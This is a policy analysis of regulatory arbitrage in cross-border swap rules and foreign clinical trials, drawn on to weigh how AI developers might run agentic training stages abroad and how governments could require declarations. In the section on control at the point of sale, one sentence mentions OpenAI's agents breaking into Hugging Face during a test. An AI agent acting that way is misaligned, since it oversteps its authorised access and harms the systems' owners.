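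In 2020 the CFTC replaced the conduit category with the significant risk subsidiary, a large foreign subsidiary of a large American company. *Statement of Chairman Heath P. Tarbert* explains that a subsidiary is excluded if its own country has comparable capital and margin requirements, or if it belongs to a group under the Federal Reserve's consolidated supervision. The five banks that Levinson named, whose conduct had caused the controversy, all belong to such groups, so the category excludes their subsidiaries.

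Tarbert, who chaired the CFTC, had a reasonable argument for this. The remedy for BCCI was to make one authority responsible for the whole group, and the Federal Reserve already does this for the large American banks. It can see losses building up in London and require the parent to hold more capital. But it is mainly concerned with the bank's safety, while the swap rules also cover things like reporting trades and treating clients fairly.

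The 2020 rule left two other openings. The first concerns what counts as a guarantee. A critical statement published by the CFTC warned that banks could design financing arrangements that brought the risk back to the American parent without triggering the rules. The second concerns where a dealer's staff work. In 2013 the CFTC's staff had advised that some rules applied when staff in the United States arranged, negotiated or executed a foreign dealer's swap. After the industry protested, the CFTC suspended that advice in a series of letters, described in Mondaq's *Modifications to Cross-Border Application of the Registration Thresholds for Swap Dealers*. The 2020 rule then gave such trades "full relief", according to Mondaq's *CFTC Adopts New Cross-Border Rules for SDs and MSPs*. A trader in New York can therefore arrange a swap that a London company signs, just as an engineer in a home country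 can direct a training run in a host country.

Change has also been slow. Banks may keep relying until the end of 2027 on some of the assurances about guarantees that they collected under the older rules, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *CFTC Finalizes New Cross-Border Swap Rules*. That is more than 17 years after Congress passed the Act.

### Substituted compliance

Applying a law abroad can also subject a firm to two countries' rules at once. A dealer in London might have to calculate margin one way for the British authorities and another way for the CFTC. Under substituted compliance, the CFTC can accept compliance with the foreign rule in place of its own. The dealer remains registered in the United States, and the CFTC can still act against it if it breaks the foreign rule.

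The CFTC first has to decide that the foreign rules are comparable. Its 2016 rule on margin set out a framework for this, and the 2020 rule added a formal process for foreign regulators, dealers and others to request a decision. The CFTC considers what the foreign rules are meant to achieve, whether they produce comparable results, and whether the foreign authority can supervise and enforce them. The rules do not have to be identical to its own. It can also attach conditions, for example by accepting a country's rules on record-keeping but not its rules on reporting.

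The results of different countries' rules can be hard to compare. The European Union and the United States argued for about three years over each other's clearing houses before reaching a compromise in 2016. European rules required enough margin to cover two days of losses on a clearing member's net position, after its clients' opposing trades had cancelled out. American rules required enough for only one day, but counted each client's position separately. Which rule required more margin depended on the clients' trades, so neither side could show that its own was stricter.

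Foreign governments complain that substituted compliance exports American law, since a country that wants its dealers to benefit has to write rules that the CFTC will recognise. Other critics argue that a regulator under pressure from industry or allies will approve weaker rules. Behnam (2020), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rostin Behnam*, objected that the CFTC's 2020 rule as a whole relied on "broad deference that opens a gaping hole".

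Both complaints can be fair, depending on how strictly the regulator judges foreign rules. If it insists on near-identical rules, it exports its own, and if it accepts similar aims, it may let weaker rules through. The arrangement also cannot work where the other country has no rule on a subject, because the regulator has nothing to compare with its own.

### How much business came back under the rules

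Despite these episodes, there is considerable evidence that banks do not always escape strict rules, beginning with the rules on capital. In 1988 the Basle Committee agreed on a common minimum level of capital for international banks. All its members put the agreement into effect, although it was not legally binding. By 1994, non-member countries with a significant international banking business had adopted it or were working to do so. GAO reported that banks built up their capital as a result, in many cases beyond the minimum. A bank then had less to gain by moving, because its likely destinations had much the same rule.

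After the financial crisis, tighter rules also seem to have reduced foreign lending. Ichiue and Lambert, two economists at the International Monetary Fund, estimate that the tighter rules explain about half of the fall in foreign lending relative to GDP between 2007 and 2013. Rules in the banks' home countries mattered more than rules in the host countries. Foreign lending should have risen if banks had just moved business abroad to escape stricter rules at home. It likely fell instead because many of the new rules applied to the whole banking group. A bank can avoid a limit on mortgages in its home country by lending elsewhere, but a capital requirement based on all of its loans applies to the foreign ones too.

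The swaps that moved to London eventually came under regulation too. The large economies had promised in 2009 to introduce similar reforms, and in June 2016 the European Union began requiring dealers to clear common interest-rate swaps, a little over three years after the United States had. The advantage of trading in London was real but partly temporary, since it depended on Europe introducing its rules later.

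Some arbitrage may be harmless. *Regulatory Arbitrage and Cross-Border Bank Acquisitions* (Taboada, 2015) presents research by Taboada and Andrew Karolyi on international bank takeovers. The buyers usually came from countries with stricter regulation than the banks they bought, which is consistent with trying to avoid rules. But investors reacted more favourably to takeovers by buyers from stricter countries, and Karolyi and Taboada conclude that not every form of arbitrage is a cause for concern. Shareholders can profit from risks that the public bears, so a higher share price does not show that a takeover was harmless. A later study by Karolyi, Taboada and John Sedunov, which Frame and colleagues cite, offers better evidence, linking inflows of foreign bank lending to greater financial stability in the receiving countries, especially those with weak regulation.

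### What carries over to AI training

The CFTC's swaps test depended on a feature of the contract that banks could remove without changing their business. A declaration duty would have the same weakness if it depended on which subsidiary formally owned a training run, or on where the trainer updated the weights. The EU's one-third test for modified models may have it too.

The running example resembles BCCI's structure, in that the authorities in A, B and C could each reasonably believe that the important part had happened elsewhere. Whether consolidated supervision would work for AI developers is a question about remedies, but the case for having one authority that knows about every stage is not specific to banks.

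The comparison is weaker on motive, because banks had more reason to move than most developers would under a simple notice requirement. A bank that avoids capital or margin rules saves money on every loan or trade for as long as it stays outside them, while a developer that avoids a notice requirement saves only the occasional expense of a declaration. Moving is also easier for a bank. Moving a swap to London takes little more than different paperwork and a subsidiary that the bank already owns, while moving an agentic stage takes thousands of chips.

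Risk also returned to the home country differently in finance. Losses at a foreign subsidiary reach the home country through the parent company, which owns the subsidiary and may have to rescue it. *Cross-border banking, intragroup exposures and risk-taking* (Cuijpers and Vlahu, 2026) describes one such channel, in which a parent draws on its affiliates' resources and shifts risk towards the home market. A supervisor can trace the risk through the group's accounts, limit lending between the group's companies, and make the parent hold capital in advance.

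A model trained abroad can come back as a file without passing through a parent company, because the developer can license it to an unrelated business or publish it. Even the group's accounts would not reveal how the developer had trained it. Capital can absorb a bad loan but not the harm from a dangerous agent, and nobody can reliably recall weights once other people have copies. A developer that sells the model must still offer it to customers, which gives regulators in the customers' country a chance to ask questions. Drug regulators have built their approach to foreign trials around that point, but a developer that uses an agent only internally never has to offer it to customers.

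Finally, bank regulators started from a much stronger position than AI regulators. A bank needs a licence, which the authorities can withdraw. It sends them regular accounts, and supervisors work on site at the largest banks all year round. Even so, the person who told Levinson about "strange things in the data" was a former swaps trader at a private data firm in London. He could see them because the Dodd-Frank Act required dealers to report their swaps, and anonymised details of the trades were public. Nobody publishes comparable data on training runs, so an outsider could not notice in the same way if developers began to move their agentic stages abroad.

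## What happened when clinical trials moved abroad

An American drug company can run a clinical trial of a medicine in China and use the results to get permission to sell it in the United States. This is closer to the running example than anything the banks did, because the company carries out the regulated process in one country and sells the product in another. The main difference is that a drug company cannot sell the medicine until a regulator has examined the results.

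### Why companies went abroad

Trials for American medicines spread around the world in the 1990s. The number of foreign researchers testing drugs under US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) procedures rose from 271 in 1990 to 4,458 in 1999.

Companies save time and money by running trials abroad. *Maintaining America's Leadership in Biomedical Innovation*, Bollyky's (2026) testimony to a congressional committee, reports that early-stage trials in China are three to five times faster than in the United States and cost a third to a half as much. Companies also need patients, ideally ones not already taking a rival drug. For the medicines the FDA approved in 2008, trial sites in Central and South America averaged about 130 participants, compared with fewer than 40 in Western Europe, according to *Investigation Finds Little Oversight of Foreign Clinical Trial Sites* in Psychiatric News. When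 each site recruits more patients, a company has fewer sites to train and supervise.

Some countries also make it easier to start a trial. China used to take years to approve a first trial in humans and now takes weeks. In Australia, a company can usually begin once an ethics committee approves the trial and the company notifies the national regulator, which does not review the science itself.

China has grown fastest as a host of clinical trials. Its share of new trials worldwide rose from 1% in 2009 to roughly 30% in 2024, by Bollyky's figures. BioSpace's *FDA Raises Bar for Foreign Site Inspections as China Trials Surge* cites another count, in which China had just under 8% of trials in 2010 and overtook the United States by 2020. Both counts show growth, though they differ on China's starting share. Many other countries that want to host trials still host few. Saudi Arabia, for example,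 took part in about 0.6% of the industry's active trials in 2023, according to *Bridging the clinical trial gap in Saudi Arabia*.

Between 2015 and 2024, the US share of the world's drug-development programmes fell from 48.2% to 37.4%, while China's rose from 8.0% to 32.3%, according to a study cited in Worst Pills, Best Pills' *Ethical Challenges of Developing New Drugs Overseas*. But the total grew from 10,417 to 18,999, so the number of American programmes rose from about 5,000 to 7,100. The falling share therefore does not mean that American research moved abroad, and much of China's growth came from drugs that originated there. When a company does go abroad for patients and low prices, it also avoids the FDA's advance review, so its motive is as hard to establish as in the copyright cases.

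### What the FDA requires of a foreign trial

Before testing a new drug on people in the United States, a company must file an investigational new drug application (IND). It describes the planned trial, the results of animal tests and how the company makes the drug. The FDA then has 30 days to stop the trial from starting. The IND is the closest thing in medicine to a declaration duty, but it is stricter because the FDA can block the trial.

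A company that runs its trial entirely abroad does not need an IND. It may file one anyway, and some do, but otherwise the FDA may hear nothing until the company submits the results. At that point a regulation, 21 CFR 312.120, imposes two main conditions:

1. The company must have followed good clinical practice, an international standard for running trials and recording their results. Among other things, an independent ethics committee must have approved the trial, and the participants must have given informed consent.
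2. The FDA must be able to check the data by inspecting the site, if it considers an inspection necessary.

As evidence that a trial meets the conditions, the company must describe the researchers' qualifications, the facilities, the ethics committee's decision, how it obtained consent and what it offered people for taking part. The FDA can also ask for individual patients' records. If a trial fails the conditions, the FDA will not accept it as support for an application, but will still examine the data. A company therefore cannot use its own bad conduct as a reason to leave out a trial that revealed side effects.

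Meeting these conditions does not guarantee approval. An FDA official said in 2010 that the company must show that foreign data are valid and predict how the product will work in American patients, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Foreign Clinical Trials Under Scrutiny*. In 2022 the FDA refused to approve sintilimab, a lung cancer drug whose main trial had taken place only in China, and asked for a trial in several countries. In April 2025 it approved another Chinese cancer drug, penpulimab. The evidence included a trial run only in China, and the FDA had inspected three of the researchers involved, according to Goodwin's *FDA Sharpens Its Pencil and Oversight Tools on Global Clinical Trial Data* (2026).

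The FDA's present conditions for accepting foreign trial data date from 2008. The agency already accepted such data in support of American applications, although Bollyky's testimony describes that year's change as permitting it. Under the earlier rule, summarised in the Federal Register (2008), a foreign trial had to follow either the 1989 Declaration of Helsinki, an international statement of medical ethics written by doctors, or local law, whichever protected participants more. The new rule instead required trials to follow good clinical practice. Health advocates objected that this weakened ethical protections, according to Relias Media's *FDA amended rule on non-IND foreign trials criticized*, partly because the Declaration did more to discourage doctors from giving patients a placebo when an effective treatment exists.

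The United States therefore regulates clinical trials based on both where they take place and where the company wants to sell the drug. A company can lawfully avoid the IND requirement by running its trial abroad, but if it wants to sell in the United States, the conditions on data apply whether the trial is in Shanghai or Boston.

### How many sites the FDA inspects

The conditions have little effect if nobody checks them. *Challenges to FDA’s Ability to Monitor and Inspect Foreign Clinical Trials* (2010), by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, examined the applications for drugs and biologics (medicines made from living organisms, such as vaccines) that the FDA had approved in the 2008 financial year. Of these applications, 80% included data from foreign trials, according to PharmaTimes' *FDA inspecting fewer than 1% of foreign trial sites, OIG report finds*. More than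 three-quarters of the participants were abroad. The proportion abroad was 86.9% for biologics and 56.9% for drugs, according to American Medical News (2010).

The FDA inspected 45 foreign sites, or 0.7% of the total, and visited only 20 of the 72 countries with sites, according to CenterWatch's *FDA Inspecting Few Overseas Sites* (2010). It inspected 1.9% of American sites, a higher but still low share. *The Rheumatologist* adds that some application files were missing and that companies had submitted data in nonstandard formats, which made it harder to choose which sites to inspect.

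Even so, a low inspection rate can deter some kinds of misconduct. Suppose a trial has 50 foreign sites and inspectors choose at random, with a 0.7% chance of visiting each one. If a single site invents its patients, the chance that they visit it is 0.7%. But if the company failed to obtain proper consent at all 50, the chance that they visit at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.007)⁵⁰ ≈ 30%

The FDA improves these odds by concentrating on sites that enrolled many patients or reported unusual results. A company with a drug worth billions of dollars will not want to lose its application because of one bad inspection. The prospect of inspection does much less to deter misconduct in a small early trial at one or two hospitals.

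Arnold & Porter's *Heightened Scrutiny of Foreign Clinical Trials* (2010) points out that the Inspector General found no lapses in how companies ran foreign trials. That is only mildly reassuring, because inspectors had visited fewer than 1% of the foreign sites.

More recent figures do not suggest that the FDA has caught up. According to Bollyky, it carried out 2,732 eligible good clinical practice inspections between 2016 and 2023. Of these, 93% were in the United States and only 20 were in China. These are shares of inspections rather than sites, so they cannot be compared directly with the 2008 rates. But 20 inspections in eight years is very few for a country that was becoming the world's largest host of trials.

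In the 2024 financial year, the FDA completed 609 inspections of the researchers who run trials, down from 681 the year before. It found problems serious enough for official action in 15 cases, or about 2.5%, according to FDA's *Bioresearch Monitoring (BIMO) Fiscal Year 2024 Metrics*, which combines American and foreign inspections. Hogan Lovells' *FDA BIMO inspection trends* counts more than 1,000 research inspections of all kinds in 2024, and more than 1,000 in the part of 2025 it covers. The industry's active trials had about 526,500 sites worldwide in 2023. Most of these will never contribute to an American application, but with roughly its present staff the FDA could visit only a small fraction of the rest.

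Inspectors also need the host country's cooperation. IANS's *US House panel seeks curbs on Chinese drug-trial data* (2026) reports a US House committee's allegation that a researcher at a Chinese military hospital in Beijing obstructed the FDA in 2021 and again in 2024 by requiring its inspectors to recognise China's claims over Taiwan. The FDA has no power to force entry, but it can refuse to use the data, and then the obstruction hurts the company that paid for the trial.

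### Changes in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 the FDA published a revised international guideline on good clinical practice (Bieze, 2025, *FDA Publishes ICH E6(R3)*). A year later, four senior officials warned about foreign data in the FDA's *Good Clinical Practices Are Not Optional* (2026). They wrote that foreign sites are harder and more expensive to inspect, especially without notice, and that the host country may lack the capacity or authority to supervise them properly. They also said that audits had uncovered invented participants, falsified laboratory results and concealed side effects.

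They promised more foreign inspections, including of Phase 1 trials, the small studies that first test a drug's safety in people. They also said the FDA would publish more about sites that kept its inspectors out. But The FDA Group (2026) notes in *The FDA Just Signaled It Will Throw Out Foreign Trial Data* that the statement added no new requirements. The FDA had the power to reject data it could not check long before 2026, and it was now announcing that it was more willing to use that power.

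The government is also trying to make American trials more attractive. In June 2026 the health department announced Operation TrialBlazer, which is meant to shorten early development by as much as a year. The FDA has proposed halving the application fee for medicines with at least one Phase 1 trial based in the United States after 1 October 2027. These measures could bring some companies back if they left because American procedures were slow, but will do less to attract companies that went abroad for cheaper hospitals or more patients.

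Some members of Congress want to go much further. After three deaths in separate gene therapy trials in China, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked the FDA in August 2026 to reject Chinese data unless it had inspected the trial site within the previous 12 months. At the rate the FDA inspected sites from 2016 to 2023, this rule would exclude almost all Chinese data. In November, the committee's *Select Committee Releases Prescription America* (2026) recommended measures that included a complete ban on data from Chinese military hospitals and from trial sites in Xinjiang, where China has detained large numbers of Uyghurs. Participants' safety is not the committee's only motive, since it also openly wants to stop China from overtaking the American drug industry. None of these proposals is law, but the committee says AbbVie, Bristol Myers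 Squibb, Lilly, Merck and Pfizer have agreed not to start new trials at the military hospitals.

### Pfizer's trial in Kano

The best-known scandal over a foreign trial began in 1996, when northern Nigeria had one of the worst meningitis epidemics ever recorded in Africa. More than 11,000 people died. Pfizer sent a team to the Infectious Diseases Hospital in Kano, where it tested a new antibiotic, trovafloxacin (Trovan), on about 200 children. Half received Trovan and half received ceftriaxone, an established treatment.

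Five children in the Trovan group and six in the ceftriaxone group died. Others were left deaf, blind or with brain damage. Meningitis can cause all of these, so the deaths and injuries alone don't prove that Trovan harmed anyone. The families' main complaint was about consent. They said nobody had told them that the treatment was experimental, or that Médecins Sans Frontières was giving children an accepted treatment for free at the same hospital. They also alleged that Pfizer had given the comparison group too low a dose, which would have made Trovan look better.

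Pfizer denied wrongdoing. It said the Nigerian authorities had approved the trial, parents had agreed orally, and Trovan had saved lives. But the *Washington Post*, which brought the trial to wide attention in 2000, reported that the ethics committee's approval letter appeared to have been backdated, and that the hospital had no ethics committee at the time of the trial.

The FDA approved Trovan for adults in 1997 but never for children, and sharply restricted its use in 1999 after reports of liver failure. These decisions protected American children from the drug but could not help families in Kano, Nigeria, whose children had already taken it in an experiment.

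The families instead sued Pfizer in New York in 2001 under the Alien Tort Statute, which lets foreigners sue in federal court over certain violations of international law. The trial court dismissed the case, but in 2009 an appeals court revived it, holding that international law forbids medical experiments on people without their consent. Pfizer settled the suit in 2011. It had agreed in 2009 to pay $75 million to settle the Kano state government's claims, with up to $35 million set aside for participants. The first four families received $175,000 each in August 2011, 15 years after the clinical trial.

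A similar lawsuit would be much harder to bring now, because in *Kiobel v Royal Dutch Petroleum* (2013) the US Supreme Court applied the presumption against extraterritoriality to the Alien Tort Statute. Victims of a foreign trial would have to rely mainly on the host country's courts or on other laws.

In 2003, several northern Nigerian states suspended polio vaccination amid rumours that the vaccine was unsafe, and memories of the Pfizer trial in Kano added to the distrust. Polio then spread from Nigeria to countries that had been free of it.

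### India's tightening in 2013

Nigeria had little law on trials in 1996. India shows what can happen when a popular host country decides to regulate them itself.

In 2005 India relaxed its rules to attract foreign trials. Before then, companies could run a trial of a foreign drug there only after trials elsewhere had reached a later phase. The authorities approved 500 trials in 2010, according to an often-quoted official count. Reports then emerged that poor people had been put in trials without their knowledge, and campaigners took the government to India's Supreme Court. The government told the court that 2,644 people had died during trials between 2005 and 2012, and attributed 80 of the deaths to the trials. Many participants were already seriously ill.

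In January 2013 the Supreme Court criticised the government for failing to stop unethical trials and ordered tighter supervision. New rules soon required ethics committees to register with the government. They also required companies to pay for the treatment of injured participants and compensate the families of those who died because of a trial. Later that year, the authorities told researchers to record the consent process on video. A formula based mainly on age and health set compensation for most deaths at 400,000 to about 7.4 million rupees, or very roughly $6,000 to $120,000 at the time.

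| Year | Trials approved in India |
|---|---|
| 2010 | 500 |
| 2011 | 325 |
| 2012 | 262 |
| 2013 | 107 |

Approvals fell by 59% in 2013. The US National Institutes of Health halted or postponed about 40 of its trials in India because of the new rules. But approvals had already almost halved between 2010 and 2012, so the 2013 rules explain at most part of the decline. Officials may have become more cautious as criticism grew, and companies may have expected stricter rules.

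Companies objected most to the early wording of the compensation rules, which could make them pay when a drug failed to work or when a patient received a placebo. India narrowed those provisions, limited the video requirement to vulnerable participants in certain trials, and in 2016 dropped a cap on how many trials one researcher could run. Comprehensive new rules in 2019 kept compensation but gave the regulator deadlines. If the regulator does not respond within 30 working days to an application to test a drug discovered in India, the company can go ahead with the trial.

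Trial numbers in India recovered somewhat, but they did not track economic growth as China's did. *Disparities in cancer clinical trials among low‐ and middle‐income countries* compares growth in trials with economic growth over 20 years. The correlation was 0.93 in China and 0.02 in India, where the economy grew strongly but trials grew inconsistently. Changing rules are a plausible part of the cause, but the correlation cannot confirm this.

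India's experience is some of the better evidence for premise 4 because it suggests that companies respond when a host country makes an activity more expensive, slower or less predictable. But open-ended liability for deaths was a much stronger deterrent to them than a declaration duty would be to a developer. The later changes also show that a government can keep the most important protection, in this case compensation, while removing the requirements that drove companies away and brought little benefit.

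### Who took the risks and who benefited

Critics of foreign trials argue that companies shift the risks of research onto poorer people. Wolfe (2010), in *Foreign Clinical Trials for U.S. Drugs Present Significant Threat to Test Subjects*, warned that participants in many countries have weaker protection than Americans and that the data may be less reliable. Consent is also harder to judge when a trial is the only way to see a doctor. For example, a mother in Kano whose child had meningitis could not realistically negotiate. The medicine may also never go on sale where the company tested it, or may cost more than most people there can pay.

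Defenders reply that trials bring treatment, money and expertise. The study of cancer trials finds that industry trials mainly address the needs of rich countries, where companies expect to sell their products, but says that poorer countries derive "unquestionable benefits" from them. It is harder for a host country to move on to complex, independently funded research that addresses its own needs.

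China is the strongest example for the defenders. It adopted the international standards, built up a large industry of research contractors and now originates almost a third of the world's drug programmes. But China also had a huge domestic market and a government that subsidised the industry for decades, so Nigeria could not expect the same result from hosting more trials. Later benefits, such as better hospital equipment, also do not make up for enrolling people in trials without their knowledge.

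The risks of AI training fall on different people. Training a model in a host country does not involve experimenting on the people who live near the data centre. They may get jobs and tax revenue, though the data centre may also strain their electricity supply. An agent that causes harm during training could do so over the internet, to people in any country. A host government therefore has less reason than India had to impose strict rules to protect its own citizens.

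### Control at the point of sale

The FDA's approach to foreign data works reasonably well because a new drug is almost worthless without approval. A company can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on trials and recover nothing if regulators reject the results. The company has to apply to the FDA whether it is American or Chinese, and whichever subsidiary ran the trial, so none of the methods that banks used to avoid the swap rules would help.

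A drug company also cannot easily hide the main trial it relies on, because the FDA bases approval largely on trial results. An AI developer could leave an agentic stage out of its paperwork and still have a product to sell. Even if market countries required similar approval for AI models, they would need another way to find out about omitted stages.

Clinical trial records are also easier to check than AI training records. Hospitals keep their own charts and laboratories keep their own results, so inspectors can compare both with what the company submitted. Inspectors can sometimes trace the participants as well. In AI training, the developer usually controls the task files, rollouts and logs. If it rents its computers, the data centre's bills independently record how much computing it used, but not what the model learned.

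Where these conditions hold, control at the point of sale protects buyers but does much less for the people at the trial site. The threat of rejection gives a company a reason to treat them properly only if the company expects to apply for approval and thinks an inspector might come. If the drug fails early and the company abandons it, the FDA may never learn that a foreign trial took place.

The other weakness is timing. Many first trials in humans now take place in China without an IND, and Bollyky notes that the FDA learns of them only when the company submits the data, too late to undo any harm to participants. For an AI developer, the equivalent period includes training and any internal deployment afterwards. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, happened during a test, when no customer was using OpenAI's agents. A condition on sales could have required OpenAI to describe how it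 trained those agents before releasing them, but the break-in would already have happened.

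## What could close the gap

The argument's fifth premise is that the authorities will not find out about a stage run abroad, or cannot enforce the duty if they do. The first half is close to true today. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that American, European and British oversight has relied on computing figures that developers report themselves. None of the three has had an independent technical way to check those figures or confirm that developers disclosed every relevant run.

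A government that wants to know more can question the developer or the companies that supply its computers, or persuade other governments to do so. In the running example, the developer runs its agentic stage in host country B, which does not require declarations, although home country A and market country C do.

### A training history as a condition of sale

C could keep a model off its market until the developer hands over a full training history. The history would list every stage, including the one in B, with its date, its location, the company that ran it and the computing power it used. For an agentic stage, it would also describe the tasks, tools and rewards. A developer that had built on another company's base model would have to get the earlier part of the history from that company.

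Josephson's *A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence* (2022) shows how much a rule's reach depends on its wording. A rule for models built in California would be easy to avoid, and the big companies already had their computers elsewhere. Google listed no data centres in the state but had two in Nevada and one in Oregon, and Meta had none in California. If the rule covered every large model that enters the state, a developer could not avoid it by training in Nevada.

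A strict rule in one large market can also change what companies do in others. California requires warnings on products that contain chemicals known to cause cancer, and many manufacturers put the label on everything they sell because that is cheaper than running two production lines. Political scientists call this the California Effect, and its European counterpart the Brussels Effect. The legal scholar Anu Bradford gives five conditions for it: a large market, a capable regulator, a preference for strict rules, a target that cannot easily move away, and a product that is expensive to make in two versions.

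Josephson used these conditions to estimate how likely three kinds of Californian AI rule were to spread in this way. He put the chance at about 80% both for safety requirements on models trained on Californians' personal data and for rules like the EU's, which depend on how risky a use is. He put it at only about 20% for safety requirements on models above a threshold of training computation, because he had found little public demand for such a rule and thought developers could offer California a model trained with less computation. The first reason is out of date, since California's SB 53 now uses a computation threshold. The estimates are one researcher's judgement, but they show that the effect is far from automatic.

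His second reason draws on *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022), which argues that two versions of a product cost more to maintain the earlier in development they diverge. A developer can easily send its training history only to C, so other governments may learn nothing. But it has to keep the underlying records while it trains the model, often before it knows where it will sell it. A rule in one large market would therefore probably improve record-keeping everywhere, and a second government could then ask for a copy of the history at little extra cost to the developer.

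Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold think a Brussels Effect for AI is unlikely in the short to medium term. They model regulation as a game in which a company facing a new rule can comply, evade it or leave the market. Apple changed its chargers worldwide after the EU required USB-C, but Apple and Meta have delayed AI products in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. A small country that demanded a training history might lose access to the model. The EU is in a stronger position, because describing past training costs a developer much less than redesigning a product, and few developers would give up Europe to avoid it.

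### Duties that follow the company

A sales condition may produce information only after the agent has been in internal use for months. The home country, A, could get it sooner by requiring every developer based there to declare each agentic stage before it starts, wherever the developer or another company in its group runs it. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, discusses rules with similar reach, covering systems trained in a country or by companies headquartered there. He would start with advance notice of large runs and might later add risk assessments and prior approval. In the running example, the developer would have to notify A before using the computers in B, even though B imposes no such duty.

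The law would have to define the group carefully. American chip controls offer a model because they depend on where the buyer's ultimate parent company is headquartered, as the US Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). The same test would bring the developer's subsidiary in B under A's duty. It would not cover an independent company in B that licensed the base model and did the agentic training itself. A could deal with that case by making the developer require a declaration as a term of the licence.

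The June 2026 shutdown of Anthropic's models is an example of the strong hold home governments have over their developers. The American order limited access by foreigners, but according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the company could not sort users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everybody. International access to the more widely used model returned on 1 July, with tighter safeguards. The order was much blunter than a declaration duty, but the case shows how quickly a developer may obey its own government, even when the order concerns people in other countries.

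A developer could respond by moving its headquarters. That would be a drastic step to avoid filing a declaration, and A can make it less rewarding. Since 2004, American tax law has treated some companies that move their legal seat abroad as still American if the same shareholders own at least 80% of the new parent. A declaration duty could include a similar clause. That clause would not cover a new company whose founders chose another country from the start, although C could still question the company when it tried to sell there.

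The later steps in Belfield's plan would give developers more reason to leave, because waiting for approval is a much heavier burden than giving notice. If A's main aim is to know what is happening, it should let training start as soon as it receives the notice.

Governments also give up such rules in trade negotiations. In November 2025, during a trade truce with China, the Bureau suspended for one year a rule that extended some of its export controls to affiliates of listed companies (BIS, *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2025). Governments can do the same with a duty that covers companies' foreign operations.

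### Reports from cloud companies and chip sellers

Both remedies so far depend on the developer telling the truth. Another company often knows a large run took place, because it rented out the computers. Banks already have to identify their customers to prevent money laundering, and *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) suggests that companies renting out advanced AI chips make similar checks. The provider would find out who controls the customer and what the chips are for, including any chips the customer sublets. It would look for signs that the use does not match the stated purpose, such as training by a customer that said it was serving users. Providers would also share information with one another and report high-risk customers to the government. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes letting regulators inspect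 the providers' customer records and usage logs.

If the data centre in B reported to the authorities in A, they might learn that the developer had used 33 million chip-hours in two months. They could compare this figure with the developer's declarations and ask about any difference. The data centre would not have to look at the weights or the tasks. Ansari considers it feasible to use providers' billing records this way now, since providers already keep them for commercial reasons.

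But the data centre in B may have no obligation to A. Belfield describes a requirement for American companies to report large foreign computing jobs at data centres they own. A similar duty for overseas sites would cover a data centre Amazon owns in Japan, but not one the British company Nscale owns in Norway.

The United States could cover more sites by attaching conditions to the chips. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register already requires recipients of certain chips sold to China to screen customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that the Bureau had held since 2009 that its export rules did not cover computing power provided over the cloud. The November 2026 rule on rented chips went further than the January rule by narrowing that exception, and the Bureau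 could use the same power to make data centres report large training jobs. Few other governments control anything that foreign data centres need as much.

A lower threshold based on chip-hours would suit such reports better, because a threshold meant for pretraining can miss an agentic stage. Executive Order 14110, now revoked, directed American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained very large models, as *Governing Through the Cloud* describes. According to Ansari, the order's duties for cloud providers also covered clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. The 23,000 chips in the earlier calculation have a combined peak speed of about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, or half of that. A provider also sees only the part of the training that takes place on its own machines.

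Customers may object to their supplier reporting on them to a foreign government, and may prefer one that does not. Few would be affected, though, because hardly anyone rents thousands of advanced chips for months. The more serious limitation is that the largest developers increasingly control their own data centres, so reports from those sites would again come from the developers themselves.

A study in LawAI's collection, *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, compares nine areas of AI policy and finds strong benefits from international oversight of computing providers. One of its four tests is whether companies could exploit differences between countries' rules.

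### Accepting another country's declaration

If B introduced its own declaration duty, the developer might have to describe the same stage to A, B and C. Under mutual recognition, each country would accept a declaration made to one of the others if the duties were comparable. Lancieri and colleagues list mutual recognition among the ways governments might reduce the burden of conflicting rules. They point to merger control, where authorities aligned their procedures more closely because it is very expensive when one country blocks an international merger.

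In the running example, mutual recognition would change nothing at first, because B has no duty for A to recognise. It would give B a modest reason to introduce one, since developers could then train there without extra paperwork. It would also help A if B agreed to share what its officials saw at the data centre.

In finance, a regulator under pressure may accept weaker foreign rules as equivalent to its own, and the same could happen with AI training rules. Declarations should be easier to compare than the margin rules that Europe and the United States argued about for three years, because officials can check whether two forms both ask about tasks, tools and rewards. They would still need to know whether B checked the answers, and A could insist on receiving the full declaration instead of a certificate that B had received one.

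Countries are only beginning to build the necessary institutions. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index that grades countries, has a category for cross-border recognition and enforcement. Its indicators include whether a country's accreditation body belongs to an international recognition arrangement, whether the government has signed an agreement on AI regulation with another country, and whether its market-access rules cover foreign AI services. A country could satisfy all of these without requiring anyone to declare a training run.

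### Certifying whole countries

Mutual recognition rewards a host country for having a duty but does not punish one that refuses to adopt it. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a system that would punish refusal. A new International AI Organization would set minimum standards and check whether each country had put them into law and could enforce them. It would certify countries, while national regulators would continue to deal with the companies.

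Members would refuse to import any AI product with part of its supply chain in an uncertified country. They could also stop exporting advanced chips to such countries. In the running example, C would refuse to import the agent because one stage had taken place in B, even if the developer had described that stage perfectly. B would also struggle to buy chips for its data centres. This would put pressure on B's government as well as on the developer.

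The proposed standards would cover training as well as sales. In one version, a developer would need a licence for any model trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations, and would have to describe the training procedures to its national regulator beforehand. The agentic stage in the earlier calculation would alone use more than thirty times that many operations. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would have to report customers training frontier models.

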